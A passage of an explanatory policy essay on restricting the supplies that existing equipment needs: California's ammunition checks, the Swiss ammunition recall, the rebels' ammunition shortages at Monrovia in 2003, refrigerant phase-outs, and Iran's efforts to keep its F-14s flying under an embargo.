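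On 1 December 2025 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and an order by the chief judge, Murguia (2025), set aside the July ruling. Eleven judges heard argument on 25 March 2026 and divided over the footnote, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026). They had not announced a decision by early December 2026, and the checks continue.

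A ruling in another case suggests that California has a fair chance. On 22 September 2026 an eleven-judge panel of the same court upheld two Hawaii rules, one giving people 30 days to use a handgun purchase permit and one requiring them to bring a new gun in for inspection. Edwards (2026), who writes for a gun-rights site, reports in *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions* that the majority treated both rules as parts of a shall-issue system and left it to the challengers to prove abuse. Edwards quotes a lawyer for the Second Amendment Foundation (2026), which has also filed a brief against California, who objects that the court reversed the burden of proof. However, Hawaii's rules apply once per gun and California's apply to every box or case of cartridges, so the judges could still treat California's differently.

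In its brief, the federal government goes further than Ikuta did and accuses California of designing the system to frustrate lawful owners. The evidence for that motive is thin. A state that only wanted to obstruct gun owners would be unlikely to build a check that most of them pass in a minute, or to send agents after the prohibited people it catches. The California Attorney General's *Response to Fed. R. App. P. 28(j) Letter re Wolford and Hemani* (2026) describes the aim as keeping arms from people legally barred from having them, and adds that a challenge to a whole law fails unless the law is invalid in every circumstance.

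The gun owners' complaint about errors is much stronger. California has never shown why an old address should stop a sale, and Ikuta noted that the state could point to no regulation authorising the 18-hour limit. The state could drop both without letting any prohibited person through. For example, it could run the four-database search automatically whenever a customer's address fails to match. That would answer most of the complaint and show how many of these customers are prohibited from buying.

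### Supplies outside the shop

Even a perfect check at the counter covers only new purchases from shops that take part. Cartridges kept cool and dry stay usable for decades, and people still fire surplus from the Second World War. An owner who has a stockpile and seldom shoots may therefore never need to buy more.

Some hobbyists also make their own ammunition by reloading spent cases. California's purchase check covers finished cartridges but not components, so reloaders can avoid it. They still depend on factories for primers, the small explosive caps that set off the powder, and during the shortage that began in 2020 they couldn't find those either. Reloading is slow and requires its own equipment, so it probably matters more as a reserve for committed shooters than as a source of ammunition for street crime.

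Neighbouring states are a bigger gap. Nevada and Arizona don't check ammunition buyers, and federal law hasn't required shops there to record ordinary ammunition sales since 1986. A Californian who brings home a case of cartridges bought there breaks state law, but the state has little chance of finding out. Friends and relatives are an even closer source, because the check covers only the buyer. California's own vendors are useful gatekeepers because the state can compel them to run checks, but they account for a small part of the supply within a day's drive.

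### The Swiss army takes back its cartridges

Switzerland went beyond controlling sales and collected ammunition that people already had at home. Swiss soldiers keep their service rifles at home between periods of duty, and the army used to issue each of them a sealed tin of 50 rounds in case they had to fight their way to their units. After several killings with army weapons, the government decided in 2007 to stop issuing the tins and recall those already issued. By March 2011 the army had recovered more than 99% of them. A few units that might have to deploy at short notice kept theirs.

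Few recalls do so well, and the reasons this one did are specific to an army. The army owned the cartridges, knew the name of everyone who had them, and could ask for them back the next time a soldier reported for duty. Soldiers had little reason to refuse, because they gave up nothing they had paid for and could still buy ammunition for sport. Taking the rifles would have been much more contentious than removing the ammunition, which the country could agree on. In February 2011, 56% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to move army guns from homes to arsenals.

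Supporters hoped that the recall would reduce suicides as well as killings. Swiss gun suicides have fallen, but the best-known study of the fall, *Change in Suicide Rates in Switzerland Before and After Firearm Restriction Resulting From the 2003 "Army XXI" Reform* (Reisch et al., 2013), is about an earlier reform. That reform roughly halved the size of the army and so reduced the number of homes with a military gun. The study compared men aged 18 to 43, whom the reform affected, with women of similar age and with older men. Both gun suicides and total suicides fell among the younger men. The researchers estimated that other methods replaced only 22% of the reduction in gun suicides.

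This is good evidence that access to guns matters, and that most people who lost access did not turn to another method. But the fall in deaths can't be credited to the ammunition recall, because the data end in 2008, when soldiers were still handing in their tins, and the reform removed guns and cartridges together. Later declines are hard to interpret because the rate was already falling and fewer men were serving each year. To isolate the recall's effect, researchers would need to know where the ammunition used in each death before and after 2007 came from, and whether the person had another supply.

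One reason to expect a small effect is that even a modest remaining private supply would be enough. But a suicidal crisis is often short, and a person who has to go out and buy ammunition may not do it. Simple arithmetic about stockpiles leaves out that a delay of hours can save a life when the act is impulsive, even if ammunition is cheap and legal.

### Running out in Monrovia

Forces at war use ammunition far faster than any household, so a cut in supply affects them much sooner. In the summer of 2003 the rebel group Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD) attacked Monrovia, the Liberian capital, to drive out President Charles Taylor. It made two assaults in June and pulled back each time, at least partly because it was short of ammunition. In July, with new supplies, it attacked again and fired mortars into crowded districts where people had taken refuge. The fighting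 that summer killed hundreds of civilians.

Liberia had been under a United Nations arms embargo since 1992. In a November 2003 report on arms flows and the shelling, Human Rights Watch traced the LURD rebels' mortar rounds to neighbouring Guinea, whose defence ministry had imported ammunition from Iran. The rebels had the mortars in both June and July, but they had more rounds for the July assault. A government willing to supply ammunition could make up the shortage in a few weeks.

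Negotiators in Ghana signed a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed within days, and the rebels used the lull to restock. The siege ended in August, when West African peacekeepers arrived and Taylor left the country. Ammunition shortages had interrupted the attack on the city twice, and few controls on guns already in fighters' hands could have done that. To make the interruptions last, someone would have had to stop the shipments through Guinea, but the embargo gave nobody on the ground the power to do so.

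## Refrigerant for cooling equipment already installed

A gun uses up its ammunition, but an air conditioner can run on the same refrigerant for years. Its compressor squeezes refrigerant gas, which heats it, and pumps it through an outdoor coil, where the gas gives off heat and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where lower pressure lets it evaporate and take heat from the room. The gas then goes back to the compressor. The owner has to buy more refrigerant only if the circuit leaks.

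Refrigerant leaks from cooling circuits, slowly at joints and valves or all at once when a pipe breaks. Even a slow leak stops a machine from cooling properly within a few years unless its owner buys more refrigerant.

With refrigerant, unlike ammunition, the input itself does the damage. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere when they escape, and so do the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that replaced many of them, though to a lesser degree. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of and trade in these chemicals in stages and let people keep their machines. A refrigerator that doesn't leak its gas doesn't harm the ozone layer, and confiscating it would leave its owner without a way to keep food cold. Controlling the gas instead of the equipment also gave officials far fewer parties to police, because millions of people own cooling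 equipment but only a few companies make the gas.

### The cap on R-22

R-22, also called HCFC-22, was for decades the usual refrigerant in American home air conditioners. From 1 January 2010, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred newly made R-22 from new equipment. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009) banned the sale of appliances and components pre-filled with it, and the agency also prohibited filling newly built systems with it.

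Owners of older systems could still use new R-22 to repair them, but not to expand them. EPA's *Commercial Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Equipment* gives the example of a supermarket that adds an aisle of freezers to a system holding 3,000 pounds of R-22 and needs 500 pounds more. Because the system's cooling capacity has grown, EPA presumes the system is new, and the store must use recovered or reclaimed R-22 in it from then on. If the store only lengthens the pipes to move its produce department, that counts as servicing, and it can use new R-22.

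EPA limited the amount of new R-22 by issuing companies allowances, each valid for one calendar year. A company needed a consumption allowance to import the gas, and both a consumption and a production allowance to make it. EPA deliberately issued allowances for less R-22 than it thought owners needed (EPA, 2014). The allowances for 2010 covered 80% of the estimated need, and the agency expected recycled gas to supply the rest.

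The allowances below come from three articles in the trade paper ACHR News: Powell's *Will R-22 Phasedown Jump-Start Reclaimers?* (2012), Anesi's *R-22 Phaseout Slashes Supply to 18M Pounds* (2016) and *R-22 Uncertainty Keeps Distributors on Edge*. The reclaimed quantities come from EPA's *Refrigerant Reclamation Summary 2000-2022* (2023).

| Year | New R-22 allowed (million pounds) | R-22 reclaimed (million pounds) |
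|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 312 | 7.5 |
| 2010 | about 110 | 7.9 |
| 2011 | about 100 (planned) | 8.3 |
| 2012 | 55 | 9.4 |
| 2013 | 62.8 | 8.7 |
| 2014 | 51 | 7.8 |
| 2015 | 22 | 7.8 |
| 2016 | 18 | 9.4 |
| 2017 | 13 | 8.7 |
| 2018 | 9 | 8.0 |
| 2019 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 2020 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 2021 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 2022 | 0 | 5.7 |

Reclaimers clean used refrigerant to the standard of new gas. EPA hoped that scarcity would bring them more used refrigerant, but the amount reclaimed stayed between 7.5 million and 9.4 million pounds from 2009 to 2019, while new supply fell by 99%. EPA's *Summary of Refrigerant Reclamation Trends* says that reclamation of ozone-depleting refrigerants increased as they were phased out, but the agency's figures for R-22 peak at 10.0 million pounds in 2008, before the deep cuts began.

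Used gas comes from machines that people repair or scrap. James Sweetman, who worked for a reclaiming company, told Powell that a higher price would not make contractors rush to drain working systems. A low price can still discourage reclaiming, because nobody will pay more for reclaimed gas than for new. ACHR News reported that prices fell sharply when EPA raised the allowance in 2013, and that owners who might have converted their equipment kept using R-22. The amount reclaimed fell by 17% between 2012 and 2014.

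The official figures also miss some recycling. EPA's *Technicians and Contractors* explains that a technician may move refrigerant between machines with the same owner without sending it to a reclaimer. A supermarket chain that closes one store can therefore use that store's refrigerant in its others. Debra Goodge of DuPont said in *Reclaimers Find Opportunity in HCFC Phaseout* (Rajecki, 2015) that such reuse and stockpiling were the main reasons reclaiming had not grown.

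An opinion column in the same trade paper, *R-22's Murky Run to the End*, put the industry's stockpile of unused R-22 at close to 100 million pounds before the steep cut of 2015. Richard Winick of Honeywell told Anesi that users would need 50 to 60 million pounds in 2016. Allowances and reclaimed gas came to about 27 million pounds that year, leaving a gap of 23 to 33 million. A stockpile of 100 million pounds could fill a gap that size for three or four years, and demand was falling as old machines wore out.

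R-22 prices followed the stockpile more closely than the allowances. They rose by about 15% in late 2015 and reached roughly $20 a pound wholesale in mid-2017. They then fell by about half over the next year or so, even though the allowances were still shrinking, because sellers had more than buyers wanted.

Production and import of R-22 for cooling ended on 1 January 2020, and no general shortage followed. EPA's *Residential Air Conditioning and the Phaseout of HCFC-22* told owners that they could keep using R-22 in existing systems "for as long as necessary". Certified technicians can still refill those systems with R-22 that was reclaimed or made before 2020.

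Nobody keeps a register of air conditioners, so the number of R-22 units still running is uncertain. EPA's *The U.S. Phaseout of HCFCs* (2008) used a model to forecast the number in use after 2010. Winick's estimate of demand in 2016, 55 million pounds, gives a rough check. If home units had used all of it and each had needed 0.8 pounds, there would have been nearly 70 million of them. Supermarkets and other large systems used a good part of that gas, so the true figure was lower, though probably still in the tens of millions. Companies reclaimed 5.7 million pounds in 2022, enough to top up about 7 million such units for a year. A reasonable guess is that several million are left in 2026, when even the youngest units filled with R-22 at the factory are at least 16 years old.

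### Topping up, converting or replacing

The owner of a leaking R-22 air conditioner can refill it, convert it to another refrigerant or replace it. According to EPA's *Homeowners and Consumers*, no substitute works well in an R-22 system unless a technician changes some of its components, and the technician must first remove the remaining R-22.

Take a home system that holds 8 pounds, at prices close to those that American contractors charged in 2020: $100 for a visit, $100 for each pound of R-22 and $6,000 for a new system that lasts 15 years. EPA says that replacing old heating and cooling equipment can save more than $160 a year in energy, depending on where the house is. Suppose also that a conversion costs $1,000, keeps the old machine going for five years and lets it run on refrigerant that costs $40 a pound. Leaving out interest and other repairs, the yearly costs are:

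| Choice | Unit loses 0.8 pounds a year | Unit loses 4 pounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Top up with R-22 | $180 | $500 |
| Convert | $332 | $460 |
| Replace | $240 | $240 |

The owner of the slightly leaky unit does best to keep topping it up until R-22 costs $175 a pound. Marshall identified this weakness in taxing an input that makes up a small part of the total cost. For the badly leaking unit, replacement is already cheaper than topping up, provided the owner has $6,000 and expects to stay in the house. Finding and repairing the leak may be cheaper still, and would also keep the gas out of the air.

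The price matters much more to large users. If a supermarket system with 3,000 pounds of refrigerant loses 20% a year, the store has to buy 600 pounds annually, and each $10 increase in the price per pound costs it another $6,000 a year. The cap therefore raised costs most for the owners of big, leaky systems, who were also releasing the most gas, while homeowners whose systems didn't leak had no need to buy refrigerant.

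### Smuggled gas and empty air conditioners

Scarcity caused by the earlier phase-out of CFCs led to smuggling. The United States ended production and most imports of new CFCs at the start of 1996, when tens of millions of cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. A federal tax of more than $5 a pound had already made the gas expensive. Smugglers could buy it cheaply abroad because developing countries could legally produce CFCs until 2010 and Russia had missed its own deadline to stop. They brought it across the Mexican border and through ports such as Miami, where officials ranked it second only to illegal drugs by value among smuggled goods. Some labelled new CFC-12 as recycled, because the ban did not cover used gas and inspectors can't easily tell the two apart.

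The scarcity of R-22 also led to dangerous substitutes. Sellers marketed a mixture of flammable gases, including propane and butane, as "R-22a", which sounds like a version of R-22. The EPA warns that the mixture can burn or explode in a system not designed for it.

Air conditioner makers found a legal way around the limits on new equipment. A typical American home system has one unit outdoors and another indoors, and EPA classed the outdoor unit as a component. From mid-2010, manufacturers sold new R-22 outdoor units with no refrigerant in them. A homeowner whose old unit had failed could buy one as a repair part, and a technician would fill it on site. According to *Dry R-22 Units Under the Gun*, an opinion column in ACHR News, seven manufacturers would build more than 600,000 of these units in 2011.

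Carrier, a large manufacturer, asked EPA to ban these units, according to ACHR News' *Carrier Asks EPA to Stop Dry R-22 Units*. In *Carrier Petitions EPA Close R-22 Loophole*, Carrier told Contracting Business that EPA's decision to allow the units had surprised the industry. EPA replied that its policy had been consistent, and the record supports the agency. Before the rules took effect, EPA's *Continuing the HCFC Phasedown* explained that servicing included replacing components, and that companies could sell new components as long as they contained no new R-22.

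Owners could replace the most expensive part of a worn-out system with a new one that needed R-22 and could last another 15 years. Anesi reported that a trade association expected production of these units to end in February 2016, so some are only about ten years old. A government that restricts an input but allows unlimited repairs lets owners renew the stock it wants retired.

### Europe limits the refill

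The European Union went further than the United States with HCFCs. It banned newly made HCFCs for servicing from 2010, and recycled and reclaimed ones from 2015. Owners could still run their R-22 air conditioners, but nobody could legally refill them with R-22 after a leak. One American reclaimer told Rajecki that the European ban might send unwanted R-22 to the United States, where it was still legal to use.

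Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced HCFCs in most new equipment. They don't damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The EU caps sales of HFCs through quotas, and when it cut the quota steeply in 2018, prices rose several-fold and smugglers entered the market. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, compared customs records with the quota and estimated that illegal bulk imports that year equalled about 16% of it.

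The EU's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases adds limits on servicing based on each gas's global warming potential (GWP), which compares the warming from a kilogram of the gas with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Since 1 January 2025, technicians have been barred from servicing refrigeration equipment with new gas that has a GWP of 2,500 or more, except in military equipment and some very cold freezers. The same limit has applied to air conditioners and heat pumps since 1 January 2026. Technicians may use recycled or reclaimed gas above the limit until 2030 in refrigeration and until 2032 in air conditioning. From 2032, new gas used in most fixed refrigeration equipment faces a stricter limit of 750, and the exemption for reclaimed gas has no end date.

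The GWP limit of 2,500 covers R-404A, a common supermarket refrigerant with a GWP of about 3,900, but not R-410A, which is common in home air conditioners and has a GWP of about 2,100. Owners can convert many R-404A systems to weaker greenhouse gases. After 2030, they will have no legal way to refill an unconverted system that leaks. The exemption for reclaimed gas gives owners time to convert and contractors a reason to recover old refrigerant, but smugglers can exploit it by labelling new gas as reclaimed, as they did with CFC-12.

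### The American limits on HFCs

The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires the United States to cut production and consumption (production plus imports minus exports) of HFCs by 85% by 2036. According to EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026), the cap is 60% of the historical baseline until the end of 2028, then drops to 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 and 15% in 2036. Consumption has been close to the cap. Unused allowances expire at the end of each year, but companies can store the gas they make or import with their allowances.

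HFC reclamation has grown from a low base. According to ACHR News' *EPA Sees Uptick in HFC Reclamation*, reclaimed gas made up 1.6% of the HFCs sold in 2020. The amount reclaimed rose by about 40% in 2022, to 7.6 million pounds, and by another 20% in 2023. Most HFC equipment is much younger than R-22 equipment, so more used gas should become available as owners scrap it.

In 2023 EPA also set deadlines for equipment that used gases with a high global warming potential. From 1 January 2025 companies could no longer make or import complete new home systems for R-410A, and from 1 January 2026 contractors were to stop installing those already in warehouses. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), a rule that took effect in July, removed the installation deadline for equipment made or imported before 2025. It also postponed the strict limits for new supermarket systems from 2027 to 2032,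 set a much looser limit until then, and let stores expand an existing system's cooling capacity by 15% before EPA treats it as new.

The dispute over empty R-22 units has recurred with R-410A. A chemical manufacturer and a group of trade associations asked EPA to prohibit replacing the outdoor units of existing home systems with new R-410A units. The manufacturer argued that unlimited replacement keeps old systems running longer than their makers planned. EPA refused because the owner of a failed outdoor unit would then have to buy a whole new system, and it cited its "historical practice of allowing repair of legacy equipment throughout its useful life". By 2026 EPA was openly defending the practice that had looked like a loophole in 2010, when manufacturers were selling empty R-22 units.

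EPA can relax its equipment rules but not the cap, which Congress set. Because EPA lifted the installation deadline, more R-410A systems will need servicing when the cap halves in 2029. The contractors' association ACCA had asked for the deadline to be lifted, but it warned members about the likely cost in *EPA lifts R-410A installation deadline, but refrigerant prices could rise*. EPA lists higher HFC costs and extra emissions among the rule's effects but gives no dollar estimate for either.

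Industry associations sued over the change in June, and one called it "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). State attorneys general and the Natural Resources Defense Council later sued too (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is suing because it thinks EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). The cap itself looks secure, because in June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to EPA's programme under the AIM Act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

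### Gas still in old equipment

A cap on new gas does not control the gas already in machines and materials. Lickley and colleagues (2020) estimated how much CFC remained in these "banks" and how fast it was escaping. Earlier assessments had calculated the banks by subtracting estimated past emissions from recorded production. Because the result is a small difference between two large totals, a modest error in either could distort it badly. Lickley and colleagues instead started with plausible ranges for production, leak rates and bank sizes, then used measurements of atmospheric CFCs to work out which combinations were most likely.

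"Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate" (2020) reports that the banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the gas still held in existing equipment and foam, were larger than recent assessments had suggested. They could account for much of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 still entering the air. If nobody collects this gas, it could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and have the same warming effect as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Much of the CFC-11 is in insulating foam, which needs no topping up, so restricting the supply gives the foam's owners no reason to replace it.

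Leaks from banks, the CFCs still held in existing equipment and products, could not account for a rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012. Researchers traced the rise largely to new, illegal production in eastern China. Scientists could detect this production by measuring the air, but authorities can't detect smuggled cartridges that way.

Recovering old gas requires a different policy from capping new gas. American law forbids technicians to release refrigerant deliberately when they service or scrap a machine, but an executive at the refrigerant seller Airgas told Rajecki that there was almost no enforcement. Small home systems are the hardest to police, because each contains only a few pounds of gas and recovering it takes a technician's time. A high refrigerant price encourages recovery by making the gas worth saving.

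### Earlier retirement

The American limits probably led some owners to retire R-22 equipment early, though nobody has measured how many did so or how much earlier. The best evidence comes from 2013, when extra supply made R-22 cheap and owners put off converting. Contractors also cited the coming shortage to sell new systems. Tom Beaulieu, who ran a contracting company in Wisconsin, told Anesi that the shortage helped him persuade customers to replace their systems, but that most faulty R-22 systems were due for replacement anyway.

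Owners don't appear to have rushed to scrap their machines. The amount of R-22 reclaimed fell by about 8% a year between 2016 and 2022. If the number of machines in use fell at the same rate, owners were retiring about one in twelve each year, which is close to the rate expected from ordinary wear. The evidence is weak, because the figures mix repairs with scrapping and leave out reuse by the same owner, but if many owners had retired machines early, the amount reclaimed should have risen sharply. Most likely, owners of badly leaking systems retired them a few years sooner than they otherwise would have, while the rest waited for their machines to wear out.

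Hardly any Americans lost the use of a working air conditioner. The cap stopped the stock of R-22 equipment from growing and made leaks expensive. Most of the rest of the decline came as old systems wore out and people replaced them with new ones that cooled just as well. This kind of turnover can take decades. Companies reclaimed 1.7 million pounds of CFC-12 in 2000 and about 66,000 pounds in 2022, a fall of 96%, but some was still coming out of old machines 26 years after the cut-off.

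## Spare parts for military aircraft already delivered

A fighter aircraft has thousands of parts that wear out at different rates, and one broken part can ground it. Many of those parts are available only from the country that built the aircraft.

Since 1979 the United States has tried to ground Iran's American-built fighters by withholding spare parts. The Shah, then an American ally, ordered the F-14 Tomcat in 1974. Grumman built the fighter, and its radar could guide missiles to targets 100 miles away. Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* reports that Iran received 79 of them, along with a maintenance package, ten years of spare parts and pilot training. After a revolution overthrew the Shah in early 1979, Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran that November. President Jimmy Carter responded with sanctions meant partly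 to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

Iran's F-14s looked unusually easy to ground because only Iran and the US Navy ever flew the aircraft, so no third country had a fleet's worth of parts to sell. In 1981 an Iranian agent asked Grumman's London office for F-14 parts. The US government refused the company a licence, according to Trench Art, a site run by the defence journalist David Axe. The CIA found in *Iran's Air Force* (1984) that Iran could buy tyres and seats for its American aircraft fairly easily. Iran ordered many parts just by contacting companies listed in a Swiss defence publication. But F-14 parts were almost impossible to get.

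American analysts expected withholding spare parts to work quickly. The CIA's *Iran* (1980), a memo based on information up to 1 May of that year, predicted that few if any of Iran's F-14s would be airworthy after December. Iraq invaded in September, and within days Iran had about a dozen F-14s patrolling the border. A few could probably still fly 45 years later.

### How many F-14s a well-supplied navy keeps ready

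Fighters are unavailable much of the time even when the manufacturer is free to ship parts. From 1993 to 2000, on average about 62% of the US Navy's own F-14As, the model Iran bought, could perform at least one of their missions, according to *Navy Inventory* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The yearly figure never rose above 68%.

Missing parts were only one of the reasons Navy F-14s were out of action. They kept between 4.3% and 16.8% of the aircraft out of service, depending on the year and the model. As of June 2000, the Navy was taking an average of 185 days to fill orders for 229 parts that F-14s needed for their missions. The aircraft's age was part of the problem. The Navy had not bought one type of transmitter for at least ten years, and the only company willing to make it insisted on an order of 100. The new transmitters then had trouble passing a quality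 test.

Navy mechanics took parts from one F-14 to repair another, a practice called cannibalisation, between 16 and 27 times per 100 flying hours. The true rate was probably higher, because a Navy study group had found that crews might leave as many as half of cannibalisations unreported.

It is fairer to compare Iran's F-14 fleet with the U.S. Navy's than with one in which every aircraft is ready. Iran had about 70 F-14s in 1984. If it had matched the American average, about 44 of them would have been ready, so the embargo, the war or the revolution needs to explain only a shortfall below that number.

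### Counting Iran's F-14s

Iran doesn't publish readiness figures, so outsiders estimate them. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) counted aircraft in satellite photographs and assumed that fighters hidden in shelters could not fly, because analysts saw none of the activity that usually surrounds working aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* relied on Iranian airmen, most of whom would speak only anonymously, and warns that people repeatedly tampered with the air force's records. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy and the Austrian analyst Tom Cooper gave their estimates to Michigan Public. The figure for 2019 comes from a survey by the trade publication FlightGlobal, cited in The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019).

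| Date | F-14s able to fly | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 30 of 76 | CIA |
| End of 1983 | 14 to 20 | CIA |
| July 1984 | 10 to 15 of 70 | CIA |
| 1984 | about 15 | Farhad Nassirkhani, an Iranian air force major, in Trench Art |
| 1984 | 40 | Air & Space Magazine |
| 1986 | 25 | Air & Space Magazine |
| War with Iraq, 1980–88 | 20 to 30 | Nadimi |
| 1988 | 34 of 68 | Trench Art |
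| 2019 | about 24 | FlightGlobal |
| 2025 | about 12 | Trench Art |
| Start of the 2026 conflict | about 10 | Cooper |

The figures differ most for 1984. The CIA could have missed aircraft in shelters, but an Iranian officer's figure matches its own, so 40 seems too high. The sources may also have defined "operational" differently. An air force might count a fighter that needs a week's work, while an analyst looking for signs of flying would leave it out.

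Even the CIA's figures for Iran's working aircraft don't fall steadily. Its analysts noticed that Iran had slightly more at the end of 1983 than six months earlier, despite the war. They guessed that mechanics had become better at cannibalising aircraft for parts, or that crews were flying with some systems broken.

The embargo was only part of the reason so few aircraft could fly. Air & Space Magazine blames heavy flying and a lack of qualified mechanics more than a lack of parts. The new government had purged the air force, whose officers it distrusted, and the American technicians had gone home. By 1984, according to the CIA, some ground crew were sabotaging aircraft out of resentment towards the pilots, and had forced several F-14s into emergency landings. The agency still thought restrictions on American parts had played a key role.

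The record of Iran's other American aircraft suggests that it mattered where else their parts could be bought. Many countries flew the older F-4 fighter. By the CIA's figures, the share of Iran's F-4s able to fly fell from 50% to 44% between September 1980 and July 1984, while the share of F-14s fell from 40% to 21%. The F-5, another widely used fighter, does not fit this pattern, because its share fell from 60% to 25%. However, the agency's F-5 figures are shaky, because in 1984 it put the fleet at the start of the war at 175, while its 1980 memo had counted only 135.

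Iran's transport aircraft did best. Iran re-registered its military Boeing 707s and 747s as civilian and bought parts for them on that basis. At the end of 1983 the CIA counted twelve 747s able to fly and none grounded.

### Living off the warehouse and the other aircraft

Iran began with a large stockpile, but a ten-year supply of parts lasts ten years only at the peacetime rate of use the planners assumed. If wartime flying wears out parts three times as fast, the supply lasts three years and four months. Iranian F-14s flew patrols of four to six hours, refuelling in the air two or three times. Nadimi told Michigan Public that Iran used up its stocks very quickly.

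Iran next turned to cannibalising its aircraft. The CIA saw it stripping F-14s for parts before the war with Iraq started. This works because a grounded aircraft usually has only one or two broken parts and thousands of good ones.

A hypothetical fleet has ten aircraft, each with one radar, one fuel pump and one flight computer. A radar fails on one, a pump on another and a computer on a third. Without spares, these three aircraft cannot fly. But if mechanics gather all the faults into one aircraft, by taking the good pump and computer from the one with the broken radar to repair the other two, nine of the ten can fly.

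Stripping parked aircraft for parts can hide a shortage for years. Suppose an air force has 60 aircraft but flies only 20, and takes parts from the other 40 as needed. Each flying aircraft wears out a pump every four years on average, so the fleet uses five pumps a year. The parked aircraft can supply them for eight years. After that, a quarter of the aircraft still flying drop out of service each year.

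| End of year | Good pumps in parked aircraft | Aircraft flying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 9 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 |

Someone who counted only the flying aircraft would see no change for eight years, then a fall from 20 to six over the next four years. If even two pumps a year were smuggled in, the parked aircraft would last 13 years instead of eight, and the fleet would then shrink towards eight aircraft instead of none.

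Real cannibalisation is less efficient than this. GAO found that it takes at least twice the work of an ordinary repair, because mechanics have to remove and install parts on two aircraft. In an extreme case, American crews removed or reinstalled a single component of another Navy aircraft, the EA-6B, 16 times in six days. Cannibalisation can also damage both aircraft, and a used part wears out sooner than one from the supply system. A fleet that relies on used parts therefore needs more of them each year, which shortens the time it can keep flying.

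By September 1984 Iran seemed to be near that end. The CIA reported that the country had almost used up the parts in its stripped aircraft. Four years later, if Trench Art's figure is right, twice as many F-14s could fly. The fleet lasted longer than expected because Iran was also getting parts from elsewhere.

### Homemade, smuggled and surplus parts

Iran got some of its spare parts from the United States government. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran arms in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. The shipments reportedly included Phoenix missiles and bomb racks, and the Iranian air force quickly used up the spare parts it got from the deal.

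Iran also tried to make parts itself. The CIA reported that an early attempt to manufacture engine parts for the F-4, with help from Swiss and Filipino technicians, had met with little success. Iran's aircraft industry later overhauled F-14s and added weapons to them, but The National Interest reports that Iranian companies struggled to make all the specialised parts the aircraft needed. Homemade parts eased some shortages but not others, because a workshop can copy a seal or a bracket from a sample more easily than a radar component.

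Iran used brokers and front companies to buy much of what it couldn't make. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people while investigating claims that F-14 parts stolen from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk had gone to Iran. In 1998 they arrested Parviz Lavi at his home on Long Island for trying to buy engine parts and ship them to Iran through the Netherlands. A court sentenced him to five years in prison.

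In another case from 1998, a Californian company called Multicore asked a San Diego dealer for the price of air-intake seals that fitted only the F-14. The dealer told customs officials, who discovered that Multicore had made 399 payments totaling $2.26 million to parts brokers since 1995. The payments averaged less than $6,000, so few would have stood out. Most of Multicore's shipments went through Singapore. Investigators then examined 18 companies that had supplied the company.

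The dealer was able to spot the buyer because the part had only one use. This became even easier in 2006, when the US Navy retired its last F-14s and Iran became the only country flying them. After that, anyone who wanted a part that fitted only the F-14 was almost certainly buying for Iran or for a museum. Sellers of cartridges or refrigerant seldom have such a clear sign that a customer is suspicious.

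The Pentagon nevertheless sold such parts itself, at regular public auctions of surplus equipment. Investigators who confiscated Multicore's stock passed it to the surplus office, and in 2005 a company alleged to be Iranian bought the same parts from the military. The Pentagon suspended sales of all parts usable on the F-14 in early 2007, but the Government Accountability Office found that about 1,400 were still sold that February. Truthdig's *Pentagon Sold Banned Jet Equipment* quotes a Los Angeles Times report that nobody knew whether any had reached Iran.

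The United States then began destroying F-14 parts as well as guarding them. Federal agents seized four F-14s in California in 2007, three of them from museums, because nobody had properly stripped them. A 2008 law banned trade in F-14 components. The Pentagon had about 150 retired F-14s, which it would normally have stored in the Arizona desert in case it needed them again. Its contractors crushed and shredded many of them instead.

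Shredding the retired F-14s addressed a risk that no export ban could have removed: a thief or a careless clerk could let parts out as long as the aircraft existed. They were the world's largest reserve of F-14 parts. The United States could destroy them because it had stopped flying the F-14, which would not have been possible ten years earlier.

Even so, some parts were already outside the military's control. American investigators said in 2014 that Israeli arms dealers had twice tried to send F-14 spares to Iran. In 2016 an aviation enthusiast and a railway worker found the remains of two F-14s on private land in Texas, where a contractor had taken them to scrap in the 1980s. The published evidence doesn't show how much the shredding reduced smuggling, because only failed shipments are on record. Estimates of Iran's working fleet fall after 2019, but by then the aircraft were more than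 40 years old.

### Fighters without radar or missiles

An F-14 that could take off could still be of little use in a fight, because much of its value lay in its radar and Phoenix missiles, which were harder to keep working than the airframe. According to Trench Art, only two of the 34 F-14s that could fly in 1988 had working radars.

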